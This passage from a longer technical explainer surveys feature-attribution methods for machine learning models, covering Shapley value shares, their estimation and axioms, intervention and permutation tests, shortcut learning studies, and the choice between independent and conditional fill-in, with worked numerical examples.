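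Koenen and colleagues define games at three levels. The first shares the entropy of each output separately. The second, the sequential level, shares the entropy that remains in each output once the earlier ones are known. The third shares the joint entropy of all the outputs. Koenen and colleagues prove that a feature's shares at the sequential level add up to its joint share. Subtracting the joint share from the sum of the feature's separate shares gives its effect on the dependence between the outputs.

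They applied this to a model of bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks. On one weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. reduced the uncertainty about the day as a whole and strengthened the links between the blocks. They also compared two similarly accurate models for forecasting electricity use. Links between time steps contributed more to the shares for Chronos, a general-purpose model, than to those for DeepAR, but two ways of estimating this contribution gave quite different results for Chronos.

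### Cost and sampling

Computing exact shares requires the value of every possible subset of the features. For one feature among 40, there are over 500 billion sets of other features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing the shares exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

The weights make this more feasible than it sounds. Each size of set has the same total weight, and there are few very small or very large sets, so each of those weighs more than a mid-sized one. Watson and colleagues calculate that for 40 features, just over 0.1% of the sets carry half of the weight. But covering 90% of the weight takes more than half of all sets.

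Programs usually estimate the shares by sampling. A program draws a random order, reveals the features one by one, records what each adds, and repeats. In SAGE, the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve the typical error. The program can estimate this error as it runs and stop when it is small enough. Following each random order with its reverse also helps, and gives exact shares if the features interact only in pairs.

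KernelSHAP, part of the widely used SHAP software, instead fits a weighted linear regression to the values of sampled subsets. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression and reports more accurate estimates than KernelSHAP or sampling orders. Other methods fit a simpler model to the values and compute that model's shares exactly. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) reports that some of these estimates can remain biased even with unlimited queries. For decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the trees' structure.

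*ShapleyOG* (2026) points out that the common sampling schemes choose their subsets before observing any values and distinguish between subsets only by size. Even so, Shapley's defenders have answered the objection about the amount of computation better than any other. The remaining objections would apply even if exact shares required no computation.

### The axioms do not choose the game

The axioms determine how to share a value among the features, but the analyst must still choose the value function. Sarpong and Commey write that this is often the most consequential modelling choice. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

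A linear model was given ten features but used only three of them to predict how diabetes will progress. One version of the Shapley calculation gave non-zero shares to the seven unused features, and another gave them zero. The versions differ in whether the values substituted for missing features depend on the known features. Each version satisfies the axioms for its own value function, so the axioms don't determine which to use.

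*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) adds that the shares depend on what counts as a separate feature. Suppose every tagged image in the example has a second, identical tag, so that revealing one tag reveals the other. The classifier's predictions stay the same, but the tag's share falls from 0.204 bits to 0.158 (0.079 for each copy), and the shape's share rises from 0.327 to 0.373.

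This happens because the tag is now less likely to come after the shape, when it adds the most bits. If we share the probability instead, the tag adds the same amount in every order, so the two tags get 0.075 each and their total stays at 0.15. The objection therefore matters most when a feature's contribution depends on which features are already known, which is also when an average over orders is most needed.

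*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) addresses this problem by dropping the symmetry axiom. If one feature causes another, the calculation can use only the orders in which the cause comes first, so an exact copy gets nothing and the other features' shares don't change. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on what the user knows about causes.

They also question the additivity axiom, which game theorists have called "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and dummy. Adding two games has no obvious meaning for many models. But without the axiom, a rule could ignore differences between features, for example by splitting the total equally among all the features that have any effect, even in a simple linear model.

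### What an average can hide

The tag gets almost the same share in two classifiers that use it very differently. For a patient with both features, its share of the bits is 0.204 in the original classifier and 0.206 in the one where either feature is enough. Knowing the shape increases what the tag adds in the original classifier but reduces it to zero in the other.

Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent and each average zero. If any feature is missing, the average output is zero, so the whole output is credited to whichever feature is added last. With the values 10, 0.5 and 0.2, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. An equal split makes sense if the question is which features were needed, but it doesn't show how much their values differ in size.

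*MinShap* (2026) describes a related problem in choosing which features to keep. A feature can have a positive share even if it adds nothing once the others are known. That share may mislead someone deciding what to measure, but it helps someone looking for a hidden tag that a removal score would miss.

Defenders reply that shares were never meant to show interactions, and that separate terms can. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, which add interactions among up to n features and, when n covers all the features, break the value down exactly. For two features, the interaction term is:

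u(both) − u(tag) − u(shape) + u(neither)

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the general formula, which averages this difference over the sets of other features. A positive value means the features complement each other, and a negative value means they are redundant. The term is 0.276 bits for the original classifier and −0.412 bits for the one where either feature is enough, so it distinguishes the two cases, which the shares could not do.

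However, the interaction terms can be defined in more than one way. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the usual axioms no longer determine a unique answer once they are extended to interactions. It restores uniqueness by also requiring the terms to approximate the value of every subset as closely as possible. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) adds a different axiom and gets a different index.

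Terms for pairs can also miss larger combinations. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) examines a model whose output depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on. Knowing any two inputs without the third doesn't help predict the output. Some pairwise indices are zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus 1/4. A three-way term would capture the effect, but the number of possible terms doubles with each added feature.

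Even for two features, the same interaction value can arise in opposite situations. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares a model that needs either input with one that needs both. If each input is on half of the time, the interaction is −1/4 in the first model when both inputs are on, and in the second when only one is on. In the first case one input can replace the other, while in the second the missing input stops the other from having an effect.

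Oh proposes reporting a feature's stand-alone effect, its effect in context and the effect of the remaining features, then labelling the feature's role from these three numbers. On eight real datasets, 45% to 57% of the pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values had different labels. Features with equal shares therefore often work differently, which is a good reason to report the two extremes alongside the average.

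People may also prefer an explanation based on a few relevant contrasts to one that averages all of them. Kumar and colleagues describe beetles that grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people tend to cite the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, and missing conditions count as absent, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. This ranking matches people's choice, but a reader can't tell from the 2/3 that the temperature was necessary.

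A positive share also doesn't show which way to change a feature. In another of their examples, a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x is the only feature and varies around an average of zero. The average score is zero and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets the full share of 2. Raising x to 2 would lower the score to 1, though the person might take the positive share to mean that a higher x would be better.

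## Changing the feature and watching the prediction

An intervention test alters one feature of an input, keeps the rest the same and measures how the prediction changes. For the person whose score is 2 − (x − 1)², we would enter a higher x and see the score fall.

A model relies on a hospital tag if its output would be different were the tag different, which is a claim about cause and effect. Such claims are hard to establish in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. With a classifier, a researcher can make this comparison by running the model on two copies of an X-ray that differ only in the tag. Any difference in the output must then be due to the tag.

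The result has a direction. Like a removal score, it can also reveal a feature that matters only in combination with others.

In the original invented classifier, a patient with an irregular lesion and a tag has a predicted probability of disease of 0.9. Switching the tag off lowers this to 0.6, a drop of 0.3. The removal score was only 0.15, because withholding the tag meant averaging over images with and without one, and half of that average was the original prediction. If a fraction t of all images have a tag, then:

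drop from averaging = 0.9 − [0.9t + 0.6(1 − t)] = 0.3 × (1 − t)

The removal score is 0.15 when half of the images have tags, 0.03 when 90% do, and 0.27 when 10% do. Switching the tag off lowers the output by 0.3 in every case, so the intervention test measures the model's behavior, while the removal score also depends on how common tags are.

Both numbers can be useful, but a doctor who wants to know how the model would score the same lesion at a hospital without tags needs the drop of 0.3.

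When a feature has many values, the change in output can depend on which two are compared. Changing a patient's age from 70 to 40 may move the output much further than changing it to 65, so the result means little unless the researcher reports both ages. Testing one patient may also not be enough. If either of two features is sufficient for a high output, switching one off leaves the output high for a patient who has both. Most intervention tests therefore change the feature in many inputs.

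### Randomising a feature across examples

Permutation importance changes a feature throughout a dataset by shuffling its values among the examples. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, added the reverse test, which shuffles every feature except one. A model depends on a feature if shuffling it reduces the model's accuracy to chance, and it uses only that feature if shuffling all the others has no effect.

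The generated data had 50 features, each of which was enough on its own to predict the label perfectly. The simplest feature was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cut-offs.

When Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature, the AUC of the trained networks fell to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, but it stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled the other 49 features together. They calculated the AUC from the precision-recall curve, while Zech and colleagues' figures come from a different curve. The result was the same for three types of network and for a dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

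The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers left the simple feature out of the training data. A measure based only on the data would therefore have rated all 50 features as equally informative. The researchers had to change the features in the trained network's input to find that it ignored 49 of them.

Shuffling the complex features also barely changed the scores that the networks convert into probabilities. A network was therefore about as confident when 49 features contradicted the simple one as when they agreed with it.

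Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly, but shuffling the photographs had no effect on their output, even though a network trained on the photographs alone was right 95.4% of the time.

A preference for simple features can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the researchers added noise to the simple feature so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature still predicted it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on the test data, and 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. An extensive search over training settings didn't help, although other settings or methods might.

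These results are striking, but the data were artificial. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens more widely. Their explanation of why models rely on spurious features also depends on their hypothesis that spurious features are simpler than core ones.

A large effect also doesn't prove that training went wrong, because an ideal classifier would give some weight to any feature that adds information. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues therefore compare each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They generated data from two features, a core feature and a less predictive shortcut, and tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two. Their reliance score is 1 if the network's decisions follow only the shortcut and −1 if they follow only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's score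 minus the best classifier's score.

In one example, the bias was 0.53. It grew when the researchers scaled up the shortcut's values, which made the shortcut easier to extract from the input without making it more predictive. With enough scaling, networks relied more on the shortcut than on a core feature that predicted the label better. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it.

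### Making two cues conflict, or suppressing one

Researchers can change a cue such as texture by editing a photograph. In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the texture of a chair. A network that labeled this image a chair had classified it by texture. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified the images by texture, while people mostly used shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks have a built-in texture bias.

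*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll et al., 2025) identifies three flaws in the experiment. The texture cue carried colours and pieces of outline as well as texture. It also filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. And the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each class's silhouette, which may have prompted them to choose by shape.

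Experiments by Hermann and colleagues independently support the second objection. They trained networks to recognise birds in photographs where the background usually, but not always, matched the type of bird, then tested them on images where the two conflicted. Accuracy on these images rose when the researchers made the bird larger, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. They also cite an experiment in which networks increasingly classified by shape as the background texture became fainter. When two features conflict, which one determines the prediction therefore depends partly on how the researcher composes the image.

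A conflict test that counts only final decisions can miss a feature entirely, as can permutation importance based on accuracy. The original invented classifier would follow the shape whenever it conflicted with the tag, so the test would miss the tag's influence.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with suppression, which weakens one cue at a time and leaves the others as intact as possible. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and its local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

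Twenty people also took the test. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants then chose from an alphabetical list of category names instead of silhouettes. The table shows accuracy with each cue suppressed, as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

| | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
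| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The first three models are convolutional networks. CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with text, came closest to people. For every model, disrupting local shape reduced performance the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the large difference between them must come from training.

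The comparison between cues is less secure than the comparison between models because the edits were not equally strong. The researchers found that shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left 18% of an image's shape information, while the smoothing filter left 52% of its texture. Some of the difference between 27.6% and 79.5% may reflect this. Another experiment, which suppressed two cues at once, is better evidence for their conclusion because networks did best when only shape remained and worse when only texture remained.

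However, the basic ResNet-50 did depend heavily on texture compared with people. Smoothing reduced its accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about a fiftieth. This is compatible with part of the original claim, that networks use texture more than people do, even if networks use something else more than texture.

Shuffling the pieces of a photograph also adds straight edges, so a network may fail because of these edges rather than the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that modern training often includes images with blocks cut out. The modern models may have done better partly because they had been trained on similar damage.

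Suppression works even where putting features in conflict would make no sense, as in medical images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on several types of data. Models for medical images lost more accuracy without colour than models for everyday photographs, although one of the five medical datasets, of chest X-rays, had no colour to remove. Models for aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to texture, perhaps because land types such as fields and housing look like textures from above. Results for models trained on photographs may therefore tell us little about models trained on medical scans.

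### Training on features that always occur together

Shuffling and suppression test an existing model. Another design tests which of two features a training method tends to pick up. Researchers train a classifier on data in which the two features always occur together, then test it on inputs where they do not.

Suppose a classifier is trained on texts that are either computer code with Spanish text or ordinary English prose. The labels fit two rules equally well, one based on the language and one based on whether the text contains code. Testing the classifier on Spanish prose and on code with English text shows which rule it learned. In a 2026 experiment, a fine-tuned language model classified such texts by their language.

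The researchers ran this contest for 37 features of text, including language, capital letters, emotional tone, sycophancy and lying. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 were usable. Each pair can be combined in two ways, such as Spanish with code or Spanish with prose, which gave 1,326 contests. Most of the contests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

The score for each contest is the average log odds in the two held-out combinations. Suppose the classifier gives Spanish prose a 0.9 probability of having the same label as the Spanish training texts. The odds are 9 to 1 in favour of language, and their natural logarithm is 2.20. If it gives English code a 0.8 probability of having the same label as the English training texts, the log odds are 1.39. The average is 1.79 in favour of language. A negative average would mean that the predictions depended more on whether the text was code than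 on its language.

The results fitted a simple pattern, in which each feature has a single number, its strength, and the outcome of a contest is roughly the difference between two strengths:

average log odds for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The strengths work like chess ratings. To test the pattern, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time, estimated the strengths from the rest and predicted the missing result. The strengths explained 74% of the variation (R²) for fine-tuned models and 85% for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model. They also predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes. This is strong evidence that the pattern extends to new pairings of the same features, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict the strength of a new feature.

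Features that run through a whole text, such as its language, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn another feature that tends to accompany them. Strength also depends on the kind of classifier, since the rankings for probes and fine-tuned models were only moderately similar. When the researchers made the weaker feature more extreme, for example by making every sentence false, the log odds moved towards it by an average of 3.7 in fine-tuned models but only 0.22 in probes.

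A single number for each feature's strength could not explain every result. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident texts were always happy and hesitant ones always sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that used neither and gave almost every text the same label. The ranking also held only partly when six features competed at once.

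AI agents had carried out most of the work, and nobody had reviewed the code in detail. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right. They worried most about the texts, which a language model had written.

Real data also usually contain some exceptions to a perfect correlation. When the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled according to the weaker feature, the classifier also got the last combination right in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the other feature was much stronger.

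### Editing texts one at a time

Researchers can't remove a feature from a sentence as easily as a tag from a table, because deleting a word may make the sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning. A counterfactual edit rewrites the text to remove the feature while keeping the correct label the same.

*UNMASK* automates this. It first screens features by testing the model on unedited texts that have a feature but not its usual label. This saves work, but it can't rule out that something else in those texts misleads the model. For each feature that passes, one language model makes a small edit to remove the feature, a program checks that it is gone, and a second language model checks that the relation between the two sentences is unchanged. If either check fails, the first language model tries again with feedback.

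The effect is the average change in the probability of the label usually associated with the feature between original and edited texts. *UNMASK* counts a feature as used if this probability falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. In the inference dataset MNLI, removing the overlap between premise and hypothesis, defined as more than two shared words, lowered the probability of entailment by 15.0 points. Removing negations from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

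Neither model seemed to depend on the pattern that multiplied the odds of its label by ten. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation, but the pattern was so rare that only 27 pairs were available, and the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The experiment therefore didn't show that the models used this pattern, but it is only weak evidence that they ignored it.

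Some edits also change more than the feature. A human reviewer checked 100 edits, and the original label was still correct for 94 of them, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. One kind of failure was replacing "never" with "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral statement. Even a perfectly accurate model should then lower its probability of contradiction. If a tenth of the edits do this, they could in principle lower the average probability by up to 10 percentage points even if the model uses no shortcut.

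Changes in the correct label probably don't explain all the results. RoBERTa received the same edited texts as BERT, and for three features its predictions barely moved while BERT's fell by 7 to 10 points. A change in the correct label should have affected both models, so for these features the difference is good evidence that BERT relied on the wording.

Features that occur together are also hard to measure separately. If a text contains several suspicious features, *UNMASK* normally removes them all in one edit, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each feature's effect. In a task about toxic comments, removing interjections along with other features lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 24 points. When the edits removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

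### Comparing groups when nobody can edit the feature

All these tests require someone to first identify the feature and then change it, which often isn't possible. Nobody can reliably rewrite a tweet as if a person of a different gender had written it, and editing a chest drain out of an X-ray may leave traces that the model can detect.

Comparing existing examples with and without the feature is easier than editing it, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose a classifier ignores the hospital tag and outputs 0.8 for irregular lesions and 0.2 for regular ones. If 80% of tagged images and 20% of untagged images show irregular lesions, its average output is 0.68 with a tag and 0.32 without. The gap is 0.36, even though editing the tag would not change any of the classifier's outputs.

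Several scores reduce this problem by comparing only examples of the same class. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, define the spuriousness of a feature for a class as:

score = tanh( | log(accuracy with the feature / accuracy without it) | )

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, keeps the score between 0 and 1. If a model recognises 90% of the cows on grass and 60% of the cows elsewhere, the score is about 0.38. Comparing within a class doesn't make the groups identical, because tagged patients may still have more obvious symptoms than untagged patients with the same disease.

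The score is also zero by definition if every example of the class has the feature. Zheng and colleagues reason that such a feature is probably the object itself. But if every cow in the data stands on grass, a model may recognise cows entirely by the grass and still get a score of zero. A model is most likely to learn the wrong feature from such a correlation, and a group comparison can't detect this mistake without new data.

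Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, use a second model as the reference. They look at the minority group, the examples in which the usual link between feature and label fails, such as contradictions without a negation and other sentence pairs with one:

score = | 1 − (accuracy of the model / accuracy of a clean model) |

Both accuracies are for the minority group. The clean model is trained on examples that all have the same value of the feature, so the feature can't help it predict the label. If the model is right for 60% of the minority group and the clean model for 80%, the score is 0.25. Comparing the two models allows for the possibility that minority examples are harder for any model, although the clean model has fewer training examples.

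The researchers also compared the score with a real intervention. The task was to detect number words in artificial texts, where sentences containing such words were also longer, and the researchers could change the length directly. The score correlated at 0.83 with the resulting change in the prediction. This is encouraging for a method that takes less work than intervening, but it comes from a simple task where the feature was easy to isolate.

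Researchers can also edit the model's internal representation of the text instead of the text itself. One method trains a probe to detect a feature such as negation, then deletes the directions in the representation that the probe uses. Researchers have taken a drop in the main model's accuracy as proof that it used the feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested the method on models trained so that they could not have used the feature. Accuracy fell anyway, and on MNLI it fell to the level of guessing whenever the feature and the label were correlated. The probe had learned to detect negation partly from information about the label, so deleting its directions also removed information the model needed for its task.

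*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) compares natural images rather than edited ones, because blurring or covering part of a photograph produces inputs unlike the model's training data. It ranks the images in each ImageNet class by how strongly a spurious cue is present, such as water in photographs of otters. The spurious gap is accuracy on the ten highest-ranked images minus accuracy on the ten lowest. Across 89 models and 357 classes, accuracy was 10% to 30% lower when the cues were absent.

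Pairs of models had similar gaps for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. Wang and colleagues infer that the training data matter more than the training method. The similarity could also arise if images without the cue are harder for other reasons. For example, an otter on land may be partly hidden by grass. Comparing groups of images can't separate the two explanations.

In 15.7% of classes the gap was negative, so models did worse when the cue was present. The class "car wheel" was an extreme case, with accuracy 54.2% lower on images where the body of the car was prominent. Such images could just as well have one of the car labels, and 63.8% of the spurious features in the study were core features of some other class. A model with a negative gap may therefore still be using the car's body, as evidence that the picture shows a car.

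## What should stand in for the features left out

An intervention test leaves the rest of the input unchanged, but stand-alone scores, removal scores and Shapley shares require replacement values for the features they leave out. Leaving those features blank can distort the prediction, so many methods average the model's output over values from the data. Researchers disagree about which values to use.

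To get the invented classifier's prediction from the hospital tag alone, we need to fill in lesion shapes. Independent fill-in, also known as marginal or interventional, draws the shapes from all images, tagged or not. Conditional fill-in, also known as observational, draws them only from tagged images. Both methods have given the same result so far because shape and tag were independent.

Now suppose the two features agree in 90% of images, so 45% have both, 45% have neither and 10% have only one. The classifier stays the same. With independent fill-in, the prediction from the tag alone is still 0.65, the average of 0.9 and 0.4, which scores 0.066 bits. With conditional fill-in, nine-tenths of the shapes are irregular, so the prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. That scores 0.390 bits, almost six times as much.

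The difference is clearer for a classifier that uses only the lesion's shape, with an output of 0.9 for an irregular lesion and 0.1 for a regular one. The tag scores zero with independent fill-in. With conditional fill-in, the prediction from the tag alone is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the tag scores 0.320 bits even though the model doesn't use it. The table gives three scores for the tag in a patient with an irregular lesion and a tag.

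| Classifier | Score of the tag | Independent fill-in | Conditional fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tag alone, divergence from uniform (bits) | 0.066 | 0.390 |
| Original | Probability drop without the tag | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Original | Shapley share of the probability | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Shape-only | Tag alone, divergence from uniform (bits) | 0 | 0.320 |
| Shape-only | Probability drop without the tag | 0 | 0 |
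| Shape-only | Shapley share of the probability | 0 | 0.16 |

For the original classifier, conditional fill-in raises the stand-alone score but lowers the removal score, because the tag and the shape now carry much of the same information. An unused feature has a removal score of zero with either method, since changing it cannot change the output. Credit for unused features is therefore a problem for stand-alone scores and Shapley shares.

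### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent fill-in on causal grounds. They distinguish a patient's real features, which may affect one another, from the values that someone enters into the model. Inside the computer, the inputs affect only the output. If we set the tag ourselves, the shapes keep their usual frequencies:

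expected output if we set the tag = Σ p(shape) × output for the tag and that shape

Conditional fill-in replaces p(shape) with p(shape | tag). The result is the expected output given the tag, so it includes the effect of the shapes that usually accompany that tag.

In the simplest example, two yes/no features are always equal and the model outputs the value of the first. When both features are 1, conditional fill-in gives each a Shapley share of 1/4, although the model never uses the second. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which requires a zero share only for a feature that never changes the value of the game, whether or not the model uses it. Revealing the second feature does change that value, because it reveals the first.

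The paper that introduced SHAP defined its shares with conditional fill-in but used independent fill-in as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent fill-in gives the right quantity, and that bringing SHAP closer to its original definition makes it worse.

Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view in 2019 and developed ways to estimate the conditional distributions, for instance by assuming that the features are jointly Gaussian. Frye, Feige and Rowat, who proposed asymmetric Shapley values, used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. They object to independent fill-in because it produces impossible inputs, such as a two-year-old patient who weighs 90 kilograms. A model's output for such an input may have little to do with its output for real patients.

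In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice of stand-in depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about any particular model and should get an explanation that is true to the data.

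They tested the first case with a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley share and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent fill-in. This was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression the share from independent fill-in is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the log odds change when the feature is set to its average.

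Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking the genes with conditional fill-in recovered more of the 40 than independent fill-in did, because it also credited genes that the lasso had left out. But independent fill-in did about as well when the model was an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations for conditional fill-in took six hours.

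Conditional shares also depend on which unused features the analyst includes. In another experiment, a linear model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but when Chen and colleagues added it to the list of features to explain, it received credit and the shares of the others fell. As they suggest, this could expose a model that depends on a sensitive feature through features correlated with it, but the share alone would not show whether the model used the sensitive feature directly.

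Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, illustrate the choice with two uses of a model that reads only one of two correlated features. In court, the model predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record, without using race. The explanation should give race no credit, to show this. In a hospital, the model predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate, without using obesity. There they want obesity to get some credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate.

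Michiels and colleagues propose reporting both parts of a conditional share, the feature's direct effect on the output and the effect of what it reveals about unknown features. For the patient above, the tag's share of 0.19 in the original classifier splits into 0.09 for the direct effect and 0.10 for what the tag reveals. In the shape-only classifier, the whole 0.16 comes from what the tag reveals about the shape. They also object to the label "true to the data", because conditional shares depend on the model as well. The example supports this objection, since the tag's share differs between the two classifiers even though the images are the same.

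But the hospital example requires more than a correlation. If a high heart rate and obesity only had a common cause, losing weight might change nothing, yet obesity would get the same credit. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses this by using causal relationships between the features and splitting each feature's total effect into direct and indirect parts. Michiels and colleagues point out that this causal knowledge is often unavailable.

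### Combinations that never occur

Permutation importance has the same problem as independent fill-in, because shuffling a feature breaks its link with the other features. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

To measure the resulting error, they simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of these were strongly correlated (0.9). The five should have been equally important, but in random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the two correlated features above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking was correct in linear models.

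The error therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model. A linear model extends the same straight-line relationship everywhere, while a random forest averages the outcomes of training examples. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features. Far from the training data, individual trees based their predictions on examples at one end of the data or the other, so shuffling the irrelevant feature could change the output considerably. More data reduced the error but did not eliminate it when the correlation was strong.

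Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also reject unrestricted shuffling and propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation it causes.

However, avoiding unusual inputs can make different models indistinguishable. Suppose the shape and the tag always agreed, and consider a tag-only classifier that outputs 0.9 with a tag and 0.1 without. It would give the same prediction as the original classifier and the shape-only classifier for every real image. Conditional fill-in would assign the tag 0.531 bits in all three models. Independent fill-in would assign it 0.066 bits in the original, 0 in the shape-only and 0.531 in the tag-only classifier, but only by using combinations of shape and tag absent from the data.

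Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the combination can occur. No patient is younger than their age at diagnosis, so a model's output for such a patient is irrelevant. A regular lesion with a tag may be missing from the training images but still appear at a new hospital, where the model's output would matter a great deal.

### Features that correct other features

A feature that is unrelated to the label can still improve a model's prediction by removing an irrelevant influence from another feature. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a paper on feature importance and causal context, cites Paul Horst's 1941 paper on such predictors.

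Suppose a disease adds 1 unit to a blood reading that is otherwise 0, and half of the measuring devices also add 1 unit. Half of the patients measured with each type of device are ill. A reading of 0 means the patient is healthy and a reading of 2 means they are ill, but a reading of 1 could mean either. A model that also takes the device type as an input can subtract the device's offset and diagnose every patient correctly.

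The type of device alone provides no information about the disease, because half of the patients on each type are ill. The reading alone provides 0.5 bits, because it determines the diagnosis for half of the patients. Once the reading is known, the type of device provides the other 0.5 bits.

With conditional fill-in, the prediction from device type alone is 0.5, so the stand-alone score is zero. Independent fill-in also pairs a device that adds 1 unit with a reading of 0, which is an impossible combination. If the model treats it as healthy, the average prediction for this device type is 0.25, which scores 0.189 bits. That score correctly shows that the model uses device type, but someone could easily take it to mean that patients on that device are less likely to be ill.

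Shuffling can also make features look important when they don't help predict the outcome. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a linear model on data that included two nearly identical features, both unrelated to the outcome. The features received weights of 0.36 and −0.36. Their contributions cancel on unshuffled data, but shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation and makes the predictions worse, so both appeared relevant under permutation importance.

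### What a feature adds once the others are known

Conditional measures show whether a feature still helps when the model already has the features correlated with it. The type of device still helps in the blood test example, but neither of the two cancelling features does in theirs.

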